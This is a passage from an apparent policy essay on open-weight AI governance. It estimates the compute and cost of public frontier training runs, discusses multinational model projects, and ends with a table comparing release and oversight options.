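Apertus disperses control well because other people can study how it was made and use the same methods to build a successor. But it isn't near the frontier. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the larger version took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the computing used in the largest Chinese training runs, and below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Its modest scale is also why its makers could publish everything without much danger.

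A public training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, at 40% of their rated speed. Alps, the Swiss public supercomputer used to train Apertus, has nearly 11,000 comparable chips, so the run would take about nine months if Alps did nothing else. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour per chip, it would cost roughly $170 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. Switzerland would struggle to justify spending that much alone, but twenty countries could afford it together.

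The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, is pursuing a multinational approach in Project Tapestry. Sharing the work could make a larger model affordable and stop any one country from controlling it. The partners would first have to agree on whose data and chips to use and who may veto a release. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, and no public or multinational project has released one that matches them.

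If such a project did reach the frontier, it would have to decide, as DeepSeek did, whether to publish the weights. It could instead keep them on shared servers and offer access through an API, and a joint body, answerable to the member states, could supervise their use. This could allow broad access and real oversight without giving any single company or government control.

Supervision by a joint body would disadvantage people who need their own copy of the model and anyone the members agreed to exclude. Governments might also use the body to watch their critics. A treaty could let each member hold a sealed copy in case the others cut off its access, but every extra copy would add to the risk of a leak.

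### The options side by side

The ratings below are judgements about each option as it works now, or as it would probably work if someone adopted it.

| Option | Wide access | Safety oversight | Dispersed control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's release levels | High for weaker models, API only for some of the strongest | Low to medium | Low | The company judges itself against a moving frontier |
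| November framework with independent audits | High for safer models | Medium to high before release | Medium, if many countries help choose the auditors | No agreed numbers or legal force |
| Filtered training data | High, with some knowledge missing | Medium for biology, low for hacking | Medium | Users can supply the missing information |
| Safeguards that resist retraining | High | Low | High | Attackers can vary their methods until one works |
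| Tracing | High | Low | High | Routine changes can erase the signal |
| Staged release | Medium at first, then high | High until the weights are public | Low at first, then medium | An API stage can't show what retrained copies will do |
| Weights for vetted users | Low | Medium to high | Low to medium | Leaks become likely as the group grows |
| Delay until defences are ready | Low at first, then high | Medium | Medium | One impatient developer can end it |
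| Public model with published weights, such as Apertus | High | Low after release | High | Not near the frontier |
| Multinational model on shared servers | High through an API | High, if the members supervise it well | Medium to high | Nobody has built one at the frontier |
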